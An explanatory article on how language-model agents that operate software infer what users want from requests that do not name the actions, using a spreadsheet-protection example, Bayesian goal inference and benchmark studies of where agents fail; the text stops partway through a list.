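# How language-model agents infer what a user wants when the request does not name the actions, and why they fail

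## What is missing when a request does not say which actions to take?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, operates other software for a person. The person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by using a website, a phone or a desktop program. Most people describe the outcome they want. They seldom list the clicks that lead to it, and often they do not know what the software calls the feature they need, so the agent has to work out which feature to use and which actions to take.

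The *request* is the words the user gives the agent, and the *intent* is the outcome the user wants, including conditions the user never mentions. An agent can follow the request exactly and still not produce that outcome.

### The agent loop

An agent observes the current state of the software, the model chooses an action, and the software responds. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps. In each cycle, the model usually has the original request, the latest observation and some record of its earlier actions. The request stays the same, so anything else the agent needs to know must come from the model's training or from what the agent finds while working.

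Observations are mostly either screenshots, which require a model that can process images, or text descriptions of the interface's structure. For a web page, the text description is the document object model, a nested list of headings, links, buttons and fields that the browser builds from the page's code. Desktop and phone systems keep similar lists, largely for screen readers.

The actions are those a person would take with a mouse and keyboard, such as clicking, typing and scrolling. The agent performs them on the graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, menus, buttons and fields on the screen. Some agents can also call tools, which are commands that a program offers to other programs through an application programming interface (API). In *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) point out that many programs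 offer no API that an agent can reach, while the GUI gives access to most software that people use.

How much the agent must infer depends on the level of the instruction. A low-level instruction, such as "Click the Tools menu", states the single next step. The agent only has to find the Tools menu on the screen, which researchers call *grounding*. A high-level instruction states the whole goal, so the agent must also choose every step.

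### A spreadsheet example

Suppose a user has a department's budget open in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, and tells an agent, "Make sure my colleagues can't mess up the totals in this budget."

The feature that does this is sheet protection, which makes chosen cells refuse changes. It depends on two settings. According to LibreOffice's *Protecting Cells from Changes*, every cell has an attribute called Protected. The attribute is on by default, and it does nothing until the user protects the whole sheet. The procedure is therefore the reverse of what a newcomer might expect, because the user marks the cells that should stay open and then locks everything else. The current help pages of LibreOffice give these steps:

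1. Select the cells that colleagues should still be able to edit.
2. Open Format - Cells - Cell Protection, clear the Protected box and click OK.
3. Choose Tools - Protect Sheet and switch protection on, with or without a password.

Excel has the same default. Protecting a worksheet locks every cell the user has not already unlocked, according to Microsoft's *Lock or unlock specific areas of a protected worksheet*.

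Two plausible shortcuts fail. An agent might select the totals and go to tick their Protected box. But the box is already ticked, and according to LibreOffice's *Cell Protection*, the setting takes effect only if the user also protects the sheet, so colleagues can still overwrite the totals. Or the agent might go straight to Tools - Protect Sheet, which locks the totals along with every cell where colleagues were going to enter their figures. Nobody could then fill in the budget, even though the agent did what the request literally said.

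A third mistake is to match the user's words to command names. Calc's Data menu has a command, Subtotals, whose name closely resembles a word in the request. According to LibreOffice's *Subtotals*, it uses the SUM function to calculate subtotals and a grand total for a labelled range. An agent that chose this command could add rows of new sums to the sheet the user wanted to keep safe. "Protect Sheet" shares no word with the request, and it does not appear in the first screenshot because it is inside a closed menu.

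Even the right command, sheet protection, fits only one reading of "can't", because it guards only against accidents. Someone determined to change a total can get around it, for example by exporting the sheet to another file format. For real security, LibreOffice recommends a password on the file itself, but that would also shut out every colleague who does not have the password. "Mess up" suggests clumsiness, so sheet protection is the reasonable choice. If the user had written "tamper with", an agent would have good reason to hesitate.

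### Four things a request can lack

The budget request leaves out several things at once. Variants of it show them one at a time.

| Gap | What the request leaves out | Variant of the budget request |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural gap | The steps. The request states the goal fully. | "Turn on sheet protection, but keep the monthly spending cells editable." |
| Concept gap | The *domain concept*, the idea the program uses to organise the operation. | "Colleagues should be able to fill in monthly spending but not change the totals." |
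| Unstated requirement | A condition the user expects and does not mention, but which the agent can infer or discover. | "Turn on sheet protection so that nobody overwrites the totals." |
| Missing information | A fact or preference that only the user can supply. | "Turn on sheet protection, keep the monthly spending cells editable, and use our usual password." |

With a procedural gap, the agent knows what to look for. It can look up "sheet protection" in a menu or a manual and find the steps from there. A concept gap is harder because the search has no obvious starting point. The agent has to work out that "not change the totals" calls for protection before the manual is of much use. It can still close the gap by inference, as a person who knows Calc well would do without asking anything.

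An agent may have to look at the document to find a requirement the user did not state. In the third variant, the user never says that colleagues must be able to enter figures. The agent can infer this from the sheet, where the total cells hold formulas and the spending cells for the coming months are empty, so somebody still has to fill them in.

The usual password, however, is not in any menu or manual, and guessing it would do more harm than asking the user. Once a sheet has a password, only that password removes the protection, so an agent that made one up and didn't report it would lock out the user too.

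The line between an unstated requirement and missing information depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the budget also has a column of approved spending limits, typed in as plain numbers, and the request does not say whether colleagues may revise them. If a note beside the column reads "finance office only", the agent can find the answer. Without the note, only the user knows. The word "totals" also leaves something unstated. If the spending cells stay open, a colleague who mistypes a figure will still change the total, although the formula survives. Most users would accept that, since a total that never changed would be useless in a working budget. A user who wanted someone to approve each new figure would have to say so. The benchmark AmbiBench sorts its instructions by how clear they are, but who has the missing information matters just as much when an agent is deciding what to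 do next.

### The vocabulary problem

Researchers in human-computer interaction encountered the concept gap decades before language models. In the early 1980s, George Furnas and three colleagues at Bell Laboratories studied how likely a new user was to guess the word a computer system expected. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) reports the words people chose spontaneously in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

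In *Statistical Semantics*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1983) had 48 secretarial and high-school students write instructions telling an imaginary typist how to make corrections marked on a text. Two students used the same main verb for the same correction only 8 percent of the time. When students met the same kind of correction a second time, they repeated their own verb in only 34 percent of cases.

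Even if a command had the best possible name, most first-time users would try a different word. If a share *pᵢ* of people use word *i* for an operation, the probability that two randomly chosen people use the same word is Σ*pᵢ*². The share of the most popular word cannot exceed the square root of that sum. Agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 across the data sets of Furnas and colleagues, so the best single name could match the word used by at most about 27 to 42 percent of people, depending on the data set. Storing the three most popular names for each object raised the estimated success rate to between 37 and 67 percent, depending on the data set and the estimation method.

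These figures do not apply directly to language-model agents. The Bell researchers deliberately studied only single words and short phrases, without sentence structure or context. When they gave 25 other people whole descriptions of common objects, averaging eight words, those people guessed the object about 80 percent of the time. A language model also reads the whole sentence, so its task is closer to theirs. The vocabulary problem applies fully when an agent searches a menu, a manual or a list of tools for words from the request, so search methods that compare meanings are worth testing as a remedy.

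People also use the same word for different things. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996), citing the 1987 work, reports that in an application with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15 percent of the time. Likewise, in the Subtotals mistake, the user means cells that already exist, but the program's command of the same name creates new ones.

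### The gulf of execution and abstraction matching

Vocabulary is one part of a wider mismatch that the psychologist Donald Norman named the *gulf of execution*, the distance between what a person wants and the form in which a system needs to receive it. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) write in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that the gulf widens as the user has to supply more of the structure connecting the goal to the machine's operations. In their account, designers can bridge the gulf by building commands closer to the way people think about their tasks, or users can bridge it by learning to think as the system does.

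An agent is a third way to get from what the user wants to the commands a program accepts. It takes over the user's share of the planning and translation, but the distance between the two stays the same. Hutchins and colleagues made this point about practice. An expert in the text editor vi thinks "delete that word" and types "dw". Repetition makes this feel direct, but the command is as far from the thought as it ever was. Similarly, an agent that has memorised where Calc keeps Protect Sheet may do very well in Calc, but that knowledge may help it little in an unfamiliar program.

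The user also faces a matching *gulf of evaluation* when judging from the output whether the system has reached the goal. Sheet protection is hard to judge this way because the figures look the same before and after, and the visible sign that LibreOffice describes is a note in the status bar when the cursor is in a read-only cell. To check the result, an agent would have to click on a total and a spending cell and see that only the total is locked.

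Language models have added the difficulty of *abstraction matching*, which means choosing words at the level of detail that the system will reliably turn into the right action. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) examines this difficulty in people who used plain English to have a model write data-analysis code for a spreadsheet. The paper separates it from two earlier problems, forming an intent that the system can satisfy and picking the tool for it. For example, a cook who does not want to overcook an egg has an intent. Realising that a two-minute timer would work is the choice of tool, which corresponds to the concept gap. Abstraction matching comes next, when the cook decides how to phrase the command. In the budget example, "keep the totals safe" may be too vague for a given model, and "clear the Protected box" is too narrow because it does not say for which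 cells.

Older systems made a bad phrasing obvious because they failed to interpret it. A language model turns almost any wording into some action, and the user cannot easily tell why it produced that one. Liu and colleagues tried to show users what level of detail works. Their system translated the generated code back into a plain-language instruction that would consistently produce the same operation, and the user could edit that instruction. In a study with 24 participants, people who saw these instructions better understood what the system could do, and recovered better from its failures, than people who received general advice on phrasing.

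Experiments by Brennan and colleagues, in which users typed questions to a simulated database system, suggest why this could work. When the system asked whether "college" meant "school", users adopted its word at the next opportunity 94 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when it merely used "school" in its answer. People will learn a program's vocabulary if they see it next to their own. But the translated instruction appears only after the model has chosen an operation. Liu and colleagues did not set out to help people pick the right tool, though they saw some indirect benefit. If a user has never heard of sheet protection, the agent has to choose the operation.

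## How can a goal be inferred from a request and turned into actions?

To choose sheet protection for the budget, an agent first has to judge what the user is after. "Can't mess up the totals" fits several goals, some better than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to compare them:

P(goal | request, context) ∝ P(request | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

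The bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal | context) is the *prior*, the probability of a goal before the agent reads the request, based on the document, the program and anything else it knows about the user. P(request | goal, context) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal in that situation would choose these words. The term on the left is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal after the agent takes the request into account.

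### The budget request as a calculation

Suppose the agent considers three goals for the request "Make sure my colleagues can't mess up the totals in this budget." The priors and likelihoods in this table are invented.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the total cells | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Make the file read-only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
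| Record who changes what | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Each goal's posterior is its product divided by 0.23, the sum of all three products. Recording changes has the highest prior, as it might in an office where people often ask for a log of edits. It ends up with the lowest posterior because someone who wanted a log would hardly ever say that colleagues "can't" do something.

The likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each is conditional on a different goal. They are also much larger than the real probability of anyone typing exactly those twelve words, but dividing all three by a million would leave the posteriors unchanged, because only the ratios matter. *Language and Experience* (2025) relies on this when it uses a language model to score how well a piece of advice fits rival theories of how a world works. The language model does not model human speakers accurately, but it only has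 to get the differences between theories roughly right.

The agent can use further evidence in the same way. With the numbers above, the user is 4.5 times as likely to want the totals locked as to want the file made read-only. Suppose the agent now opens the sheet and finds empty spending cells for the coming months. If empty cells are five times as likely when the user wants only the totals locked as when the user wants the file read-only, the ratio rises to 22.5. If the agent's priors already took the empty cells into account, it must not count them again.

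### From the right goal to a finished task

Knowing the goal is not enough. The agent must also find the domain concept (sheet protection), form a workable plan (unlock the spending cells, then protect the sheet) and carry it out on the right controls. The probability that all of this goes right is a product:

P(success) = P(right goal) × P(right concept | right goal) × P(right plan | right goal and concept) × P(right execution | right goal, concept and plan)

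With invented values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 for the stages, the overall success rate is 65 percent. About a third of the tasks fail even though each stage succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. If the request names both the goal and the concept, the first two factors become 1 and success rises to 85.5 percent. Perfect execution alone would raise it only to 68 percent. Execution can also involve many steps. If errors are independent, an agent needs about 99.5 percent reliability on each click to complete ten clicks with a probability of 0.95.

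Each factor must come from tasks on which the earlier stages succeeded, but the four stages do not have to be independent. Testing the four skills separately on all tasks and multiplying the scores would give a different number, which would be too low if the same tasks were hard at every stage.

The product also leaves out cases where the agent infers the wrong goal but still takes the right action. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks the user is worried about deliberate tampering may still turn on sheet protection, which is what this user needed.

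A bigger omission is recovery from errors. If an agent noticed and repaired half of its wrong choices of concept, the second factor would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and overall success from 65 to 73 percent. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of recovery, returning the software to an earlier state. They took successful agent runs, pushed the agent off course partway through, and checked whether it could undo the damage well enough for the remaining recorded actions to finish the task.

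Agents that carried on without being told to recover rarely recovered this way. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-source agent in the test, did so less than 1 percent of the time. Explicitly telling the model to restore a particular earlier state raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points, but the effect over whole tasks was small and mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3 to 71.8 percent and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8 to 41.6 percent, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9 to 51.6 percent. With two runs per setting, these changes are about as large as the variation between runs. Ignoring this kind of recovery therefore distorts the product very little for those agents. The experiment does not show how often agents correct a mistake by continuing from where they are.

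### Pragmatic inference

People leave things out of requests because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Pragmatic inference* means working out what a speaker means from their choice of these words over others. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017) gives the example of a navigation command, "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". An ordinary learned model considers every path that passes two objects, and ends up in the wrong place. A system with a model of how people give instructions can favour the path that a person would most naturally describe that way.

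Rational speech act theory turns this into a formula for the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, apply it to software that translates questions into database queries:

P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(α × usefulness − cost)

Words are more useful the better they distinguish the intended meaning from the alternatives, and the number α sets how strongly the speaker favours useful words. Producing words also takes effort, so a short request is rational whenever the speaker believes the alternatives are already improbable.

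But the speaker may be wrong about which alternatives the system considers. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks "What products do we sell?" and expects a list of names. A system biased towards showing every column returns the whole sales table, which the user didn't know to rule out. A user may also want something that matches no available action, such as a "product label" from a database that has no such field. This is another instance of the gulf of execution, in which the user doesn't know what the system can do. Ambiguity of this kind is common even between people. Chan and colleagues cite a collection of 2,459 conversations in which users asked experts to write database queries, and 31.9 percent of them contained an instruction that needed clarifying.

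Reasoning about the speaker helps most when the speaker gives an instruction. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) reports a human experiment in which it raised the expected reward by an average of 0.42 over a literal reading across 1,203 instructions, but lowered it slightly across 1,569 descriptions. An instruction covers only the case at hand, so a listener who works out the goal behind it can also act well in other cases. This is encouraging for agents because most of what users type to them is instructions.

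### Inverse planning from words and actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that carries out the whole calculation openly. *Inverse planning* means computing what a sensible person would do for each possible goal, and then finding the goal that best explains what the person actually did. Their system, CLIPS, adds what the person said:

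P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

It works as follows:

1. CLIPS gives every goal on a fixed list the same prior.
2. For each goal, a planning program works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together. Cheaper actions are more probable, but the person may choose imperfectly.
3. From each plan, CLIPS generates short commands that the person might give, each covering at most three or four notable actions. A language model estimates how probable the person's actual sentence is for each command.
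4. CLIPS multiplies the weight of each goal by the probability of the person's actions and words under that goal's plan, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible.

Step 4 uses only the person's actions as evidence. If the assistant also counted its own actions, it could treat having stood still as a sign that the person needed no help.

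Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household tasks with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one puzzle, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, and CLIPS infers the right one from the direction the person is heading. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. When there are two red doors and the person asks CLIPS to unlock one, it opens the one that leads to both likely gems.

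| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gem puzzles | Same, household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, and a perfect score was impossible because some puzzles fit more than one gem. CLIPS's judgements also had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the 100 human participants.

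The comparison with GPT-4V, an early model that could process images, is weak evidence about language models in general, because it was given only the last frame of each animation and the puzzles require spatial reasoning and planning over many steps. The rows for words only and actions only are better evidence, because they come from the same system with one source of information removed. A request is much easier to interpret when the assistant has also watched what the person was doing. An agent that receives only a typed sentence and a fresh screenshot doesn't have that information.

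### Who supplies the list of goals?

CLIPS needed a complete list of goals, and its designers specified by hand which actions people were likely to mention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that going through every goal, plan and command becomes infeasible when there are too many. That would be a problem for a spreadsheet task, which has far more possible outcomes than a choice among four gems.

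Leaving the right goal out of the candidates does more damage than a bad prior. If the agent in the budget example had not considered locking individual cells, the same arithmetic on the two remaining goals would give a read-only file a posterior of 0.80. The agent would be wrong but slightly more confident than before, and nothing in the calculation would show that a goal was missing.

One remedy is to generate new goals while observing the person. The algorithm in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes a few after each action, works out how a person would pursue each one, and weights the goals by how well they explain the behaviour so far. It then cuts the collection back to a fixed size, so poor guesses tend to drop out.

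*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the goals. When a person tells a kitchen robot "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetches oats and fruit, the system lists possible goals such as fruit oatmeal and fruit parfait. The language model adds, removes and scores candidates as the person continues. In cooking tasks, the method made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions. It can consider goals that were not listed in advance, but it gives up the explicit likelihoods of CLIPS and relies on the language model's ratings of how well each goal fits.

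Chan and colleagues get their list by sampling many database queries from a language model and grouping those that produce similar results. They group by result because users care about the outcome, and two differently written queries can return the same table. The list will still lack any reading that the model never produces. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) addresses this limitation by training a model with rewards for covering all the valid readings of an ambiguous request and for not inventing extra readings of a clear one. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the baselines did.

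### When a language model infers the goal implicitly

Most language-model agents have no explicit list of goals and no table of priors. The model receives the request and the context, and produces an action. *Everything Is Prediction* explains how this could still amount to Bayesian inference. If the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, then the best prediction of the next word averages over those tasks, weighted by how well each fits the text so far. In simplified form:

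P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | task) × P(task | text)

The last factor is a posterior over tasks, so a model that learned only to predict words could represent one even if nobody listed the tasks. Real models only partly match this ideal. For example, their predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt.

Models infer unstated intentions well when ordinary expectations are a good guide. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models received incomplete instructions from a speaker who relied on context to fill the gaps. Without examples, GPT chose the contextually sensible reading 98 percent of the time, Claude 92.4 percent and Gemini 88.8 percent. Another speaker meant only what the words literally said. With this speaker, Claude still chose the sensible reading in 92.4 percent of cases, GPT in 79 percent and Gemini in 70 percent, even when feedback suggested that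 it was likely to be wrong. Some people persist in the same way.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how models fail to update on evidence. The study gave models a list of candidate goals and a record of someone's actions in planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. It compared them with an explicit method that identifies the actions every route to a goal must include and counts how many have already occurred. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first, alone or tied.

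| Method | 10% of actions visible | All actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit counting of required actions | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |

GPT-4o barely improved when it saw the rest of the actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, nearly caught up with the explicit method, so not all language models share this weakness. Its lead at 10 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the explicit method.

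*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar plateau when models recommended flights over five rounds and saw the user's choice after each round. Most of the models improved little after the first round, while a program applying Bayes' rule kept improving. With human users, the models did well from the start, apparently because they already expected people to like cheap flights, but they did not adapt to the individual user.

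Fine-tuning on the Bayesian program's guesses improved the models more than fine-tuning on the correct answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. The skill carried over to hotels and to a simulated web shop, where it would be hard to list every possible preference. With human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences, the fine-tuned models beat the Bayesian program whose guesses they were trained on. The accuracy of an explicit calculation like the program's depends on its assumptions about how people behave.

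*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of such models. The version that had learned from the Bayesian program matched the program's recommendations 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version that had learned from correct answers and 33 percent for chance. Estimates of the user's preferences could be read from the middle layers of both versions, but the one that had learned from correct answers did not use all of this information in its recommendations.

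### Can the probabilities be trusted?

An explicit system that takes its likelihoods from a language model inherits that model's errors. An error that scales every likelihood by the same factor cancels out, as in the budget example, but one that exaggerates the differences between likelihoods does not. Squaring each likelihood in the table, for example, would raise the posterior for locking the totals from 0.78 to 0.93 on the same evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, because instruction training can make the probabilities overconfident. Many commercial models do not provide word probabilities.

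Another approach uses the language model for judgements and ordinary code for arithmetic. In the main version of *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model estimates how likely an action would be under each hypothesis, and a program computes the posterior. Qiu and colleagues similarly asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculated the recommendation from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly.

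Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed is less reliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks but predicted a success rate of 77 percent. A single confidence figure also doesn't show whether an agent is unsure because the next action is difficult or because the request is vague. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore prompts agents to report the two kinds of doubt separately. Doubt about the request belongs to the first factor of the four-stage product, while doubt about the action mostly concerns the later factors. Both figures are still the model's own estimates, and Matsnev lists overconfidence as a known weakness of obtaining them by prompting.

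## At which stage do agents fail, and do they lack knowledge or fail to use it?

An agent can fail the same task by misreading the goal, choosing the wrong feature or clicking beside the right button. To find out which happened, researchers can correct one stage and measure how much the result improves, or read the records of failed runs and label what went wrong. Correcting a stage usually gives stronger evidence because it is an experiment. Labels depend on the judgement of the labeller, which is often another language model.

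### Web agents with a human plan

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents correct plans for 104 tasks on live websites. They divide a web agent's work into planning, execution and replanning. Planning splits the task into subgoals, such as filtering products by price. Execution turns each subgoal into clicks and typing. Replanning revises the subgoals when something goes wrong. To isolate execution, they took planning out of the agent's hands:

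1. Experts had already marked the points that a successful run of each task must pass through. Aghzal and colleagues had a model turn these into short written plans, then corrected the plans by hand.
2. The agent worked through the subgoals in order and chose its own actions for each.
3. A language model checked whether the agent had achieved each subgoal.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, completed all the subgoals in 38.5 percent of these human plans and succeeded on 36.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2 percent of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3 percent. The plans had about three subgoals on average. If subgoals succeeded or failed independently, GPT-5-nano's 38.5 percent would correspond to completing each subgoal roughly 73 percent of the time. These failures lower only the last factor in the four-stage product, execution.

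When GPT-5-nano wrote its own plans in ordinary language, it left out only 4.2 percent of the steps in the human plans. It left out 2.2 percent when it used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that gives every step explicit preconditions and effects. It added steps more often, and 29.4 percent of the steps in its ordinary-language plans matched nothing in the human plan. Agents did only slightly worse with the PDDL plans than with the human ones, so perfect planning would have helped them little.

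But the tasks in this test leave little to infer. In one, the user wants the location and hours of the GameStop nearest to a given zip code, and wants the agent to set it as the home store. This request almost lists its subgoals, so the low rate of missing steps does not show that agents seldom miss a domain concept. Another task does contain a small concept gap. The user wants to know about deals at a Six Flags amusement park. The human plan is to go to the park's ticket store, while the model's plans start with looking for a section called "Deals", the word in the request. The human plans therefore supplied some concepts as well as steps, and the agents still failed on almost two thirds of the tasks.

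Some of the execution errors were failures of control. In the Six Flags task, the agent tried three times to choose the park from a menu that it could not operate. Across all tasks, 34.2 percent of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32 percent of the web addresses that it entered directly did not exist. Other errors were misinterpretations. An agent that had to filter by the Safety department clicked a button labelled "Safety" and arrived at a page on the company's safety practices. This is the same kind of mistake as the Subtotals one, but made in a single click. Fixing the plan rules out a bad plan, but each subgoal is still a small request that the agent has to interpret, so execution errors can include misinterpretations as well as failures of control.

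Aghzal and colleagues also let agents revise a failed plan once. The agents then succeeded substantially more often, even though their revised plans looked less like the human ones. With PDDL, the share of human steps that had an exact counterpart fell from 67.7 to 59.0 percent. The agents probably did better because they had learned something about the site on the first attempt. This suggests they had lacked knowledge that training can never fully supply, because it concerns how one website works on the day of the visit.

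All three models were small and saw the pages only as text, so the finding that execution is the bottleneck may not hold for stronger agents. A language model judged which tasks had succeeded, and people agreed with 43 of the 50 final verdicts that the researchers checked.

### Failures on the desktop

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, labelled failures instead of correcting a stage. A language model read the records of failed runs and assigned every label that applied:

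- *Cognitive failure*: the agent misunderstands the goal or the next step, or wrongly believes that it has finished.
- *Visual state misunderstanding*: the agent misreads the screen, for example by assuming that a dialog is open.
- *Hidden operation blindness*: the right action is behind a menu, dialog or keyboard shortcut, and the agent does not find it.
- *Grounding error*: the agent picks the right target, but its click misses.

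The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and attempted 316 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of mostly short tasks in desktop programs. Choi and colleagues also tested whether the agent did better when it could look at screenshots from earlier successful work. The percentages are shares of all tasks, and one task can have several labels.

| | No memory | Whole screenshots | Cropped screenshots | Complete memory system |
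|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |

The cognitive label does little to locate failures. Without memory, the agent completed 18.3 percent of the tasks and 82.6 percent received this label, so it applied to nearly every failure. It also does not distinguish an agent that misread the user's goal from one that understood the goal but stopped too early.

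The other labels depend heavily on the software. On WebForge, a benchmark of browser tasks, grounding errors affected 70 percent of tasks and hidden operations affected 8 percent. Choi and colleagues explain that web pages show most of their controls but crowd them together, while desktop programs keep many commands in menus. The main difficulty for the same model can therefore change from clicking in a browser to finding commands on a desktop.

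The label closest to missing knowledge is "hidden operations". In one task, the user asks for a "dissolve" transition on the first slide of a LibreOffice Impress presentation. The request names the concept, so the gap is procedural. The settings were behind a small icon in the sidebar, but the agent guessed that they were in the Slide menu. In another task, the agent had to create a bookmarks folder and pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar. That agent remembered the wrong shortcut. A person who knew neither route would probably have opened menus until they found the right command. The label does not distinguish between ignorance, false memory and failure to explore.

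The memory experiment gives better evidence. Screenshots of earlier work can show the agent where a hidden command is, but giving it whole screenshots raised the rate of hidden-operation failures from 67.1 to 78.8 percent. When Choi and colleagues cropped the screenshots to the area where the earlier action had taken effect, the rate fell to 60.3 percent. Since cropping adds no information about how to reach the command, the agent with whole screenshots was often failing to use information it already had. The complete system did better still, but it also narrowed the search for relevant memories and checked for errors, so its gain cannot be attributed to any single change.

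### Long tasks

GPT-5.4-mini is a weak agent by current standards. By June 2026, leading agents completed about 80 percent of the original OSWorld tasks, so XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) built 108 longer ones for *OSWORLD 2.0*, such as filing an expense claim from emails, bank records and an old report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, up from two minutes in the original.

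The best agent in those June tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13 percent. Their partial scores, which give credit for each requirement met, were 54.8 and 49.5 percent, so the agents typically met about half of a task's requirements but seldom all of them. Agents completed a smaller share of longer tasks, and no model in that comparison finished a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

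A task can contain a difficulty that has nothing to do with why the agent failed, so *OSWORLD 2.0* checked whether each agent had reached the difficulty and, if so, whether it had dealt with it or failed because of it. The agents were weakest where they had to recover facts that the instruction did not state, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice changes during the work. In one purchasing task, a chat message replaces one of the rules while the agent is working on another request, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor limits. The agents tended to keep using the old information.

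In the expense claim, the agent read the rules on account codes and compared the claim with the bank charges. It then submitted a report that could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. The agent had found the rules but failed to keep track of the details, so teaching it more about the expense program would not have helped much, though checking its work might have. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7 percent of the agents' activity in every model tested. EVIDENT, a benchmark of unstated requirements, likewise found that agents understand intent better than they verify it.

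Missing knowledge also contributed to the failures. When agents were asked to rebuild a bracket from an engineering drawing, they produced plausible models with the wrong geometry. The team lists weak domain knowledge as one of five recurring kinds of failure, along with lost information, poor timing, missing verification and gradual forgetting. This part of the analysis is qualitative, so it does not show how much each kind contributes.

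The timing failures come from the agent loop itself, in which the screen can change between the observation and the action, rather than from a lack of knowledge or a failure to use it. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up that a person would close without thinking keeps moving across the page. The agent sees the close button and aims correctly, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

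*OSWORLD 2.0* says that the failures are not about basic control of the interface, whereas Aghzal and colleagues found that execution was the main bottleneck. Differences in models and tasks can explain most of this disagreement. A small model that completes about three subgoals in four will rarely get far enough to forget a rule it read an hour earlier. A strong model does get that far, and whether it remembers the rule then determines whether it succeeds.

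### Do agents lack knowledge of the software?

If agents fail because they lack knowledge, supplying it should help. If they have the knowledge but do not use it, they should correctly answer questions about operations they then fail to perform. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions.

Their benchmark has 3,483 questions about screenshots from 292 applications on six platforms. The answers are multiple choice or a short set such as yes, no and unknown. A box or dot marks the relevant control, so the model does not have to find it. The questions cover three kinds of knowledge:

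- *Interface knowledge* is about what controls do, what state they are in and what the layout means.
- *Interaction knowledge* is about what actions such as clicking, dragging and double-clicking do.
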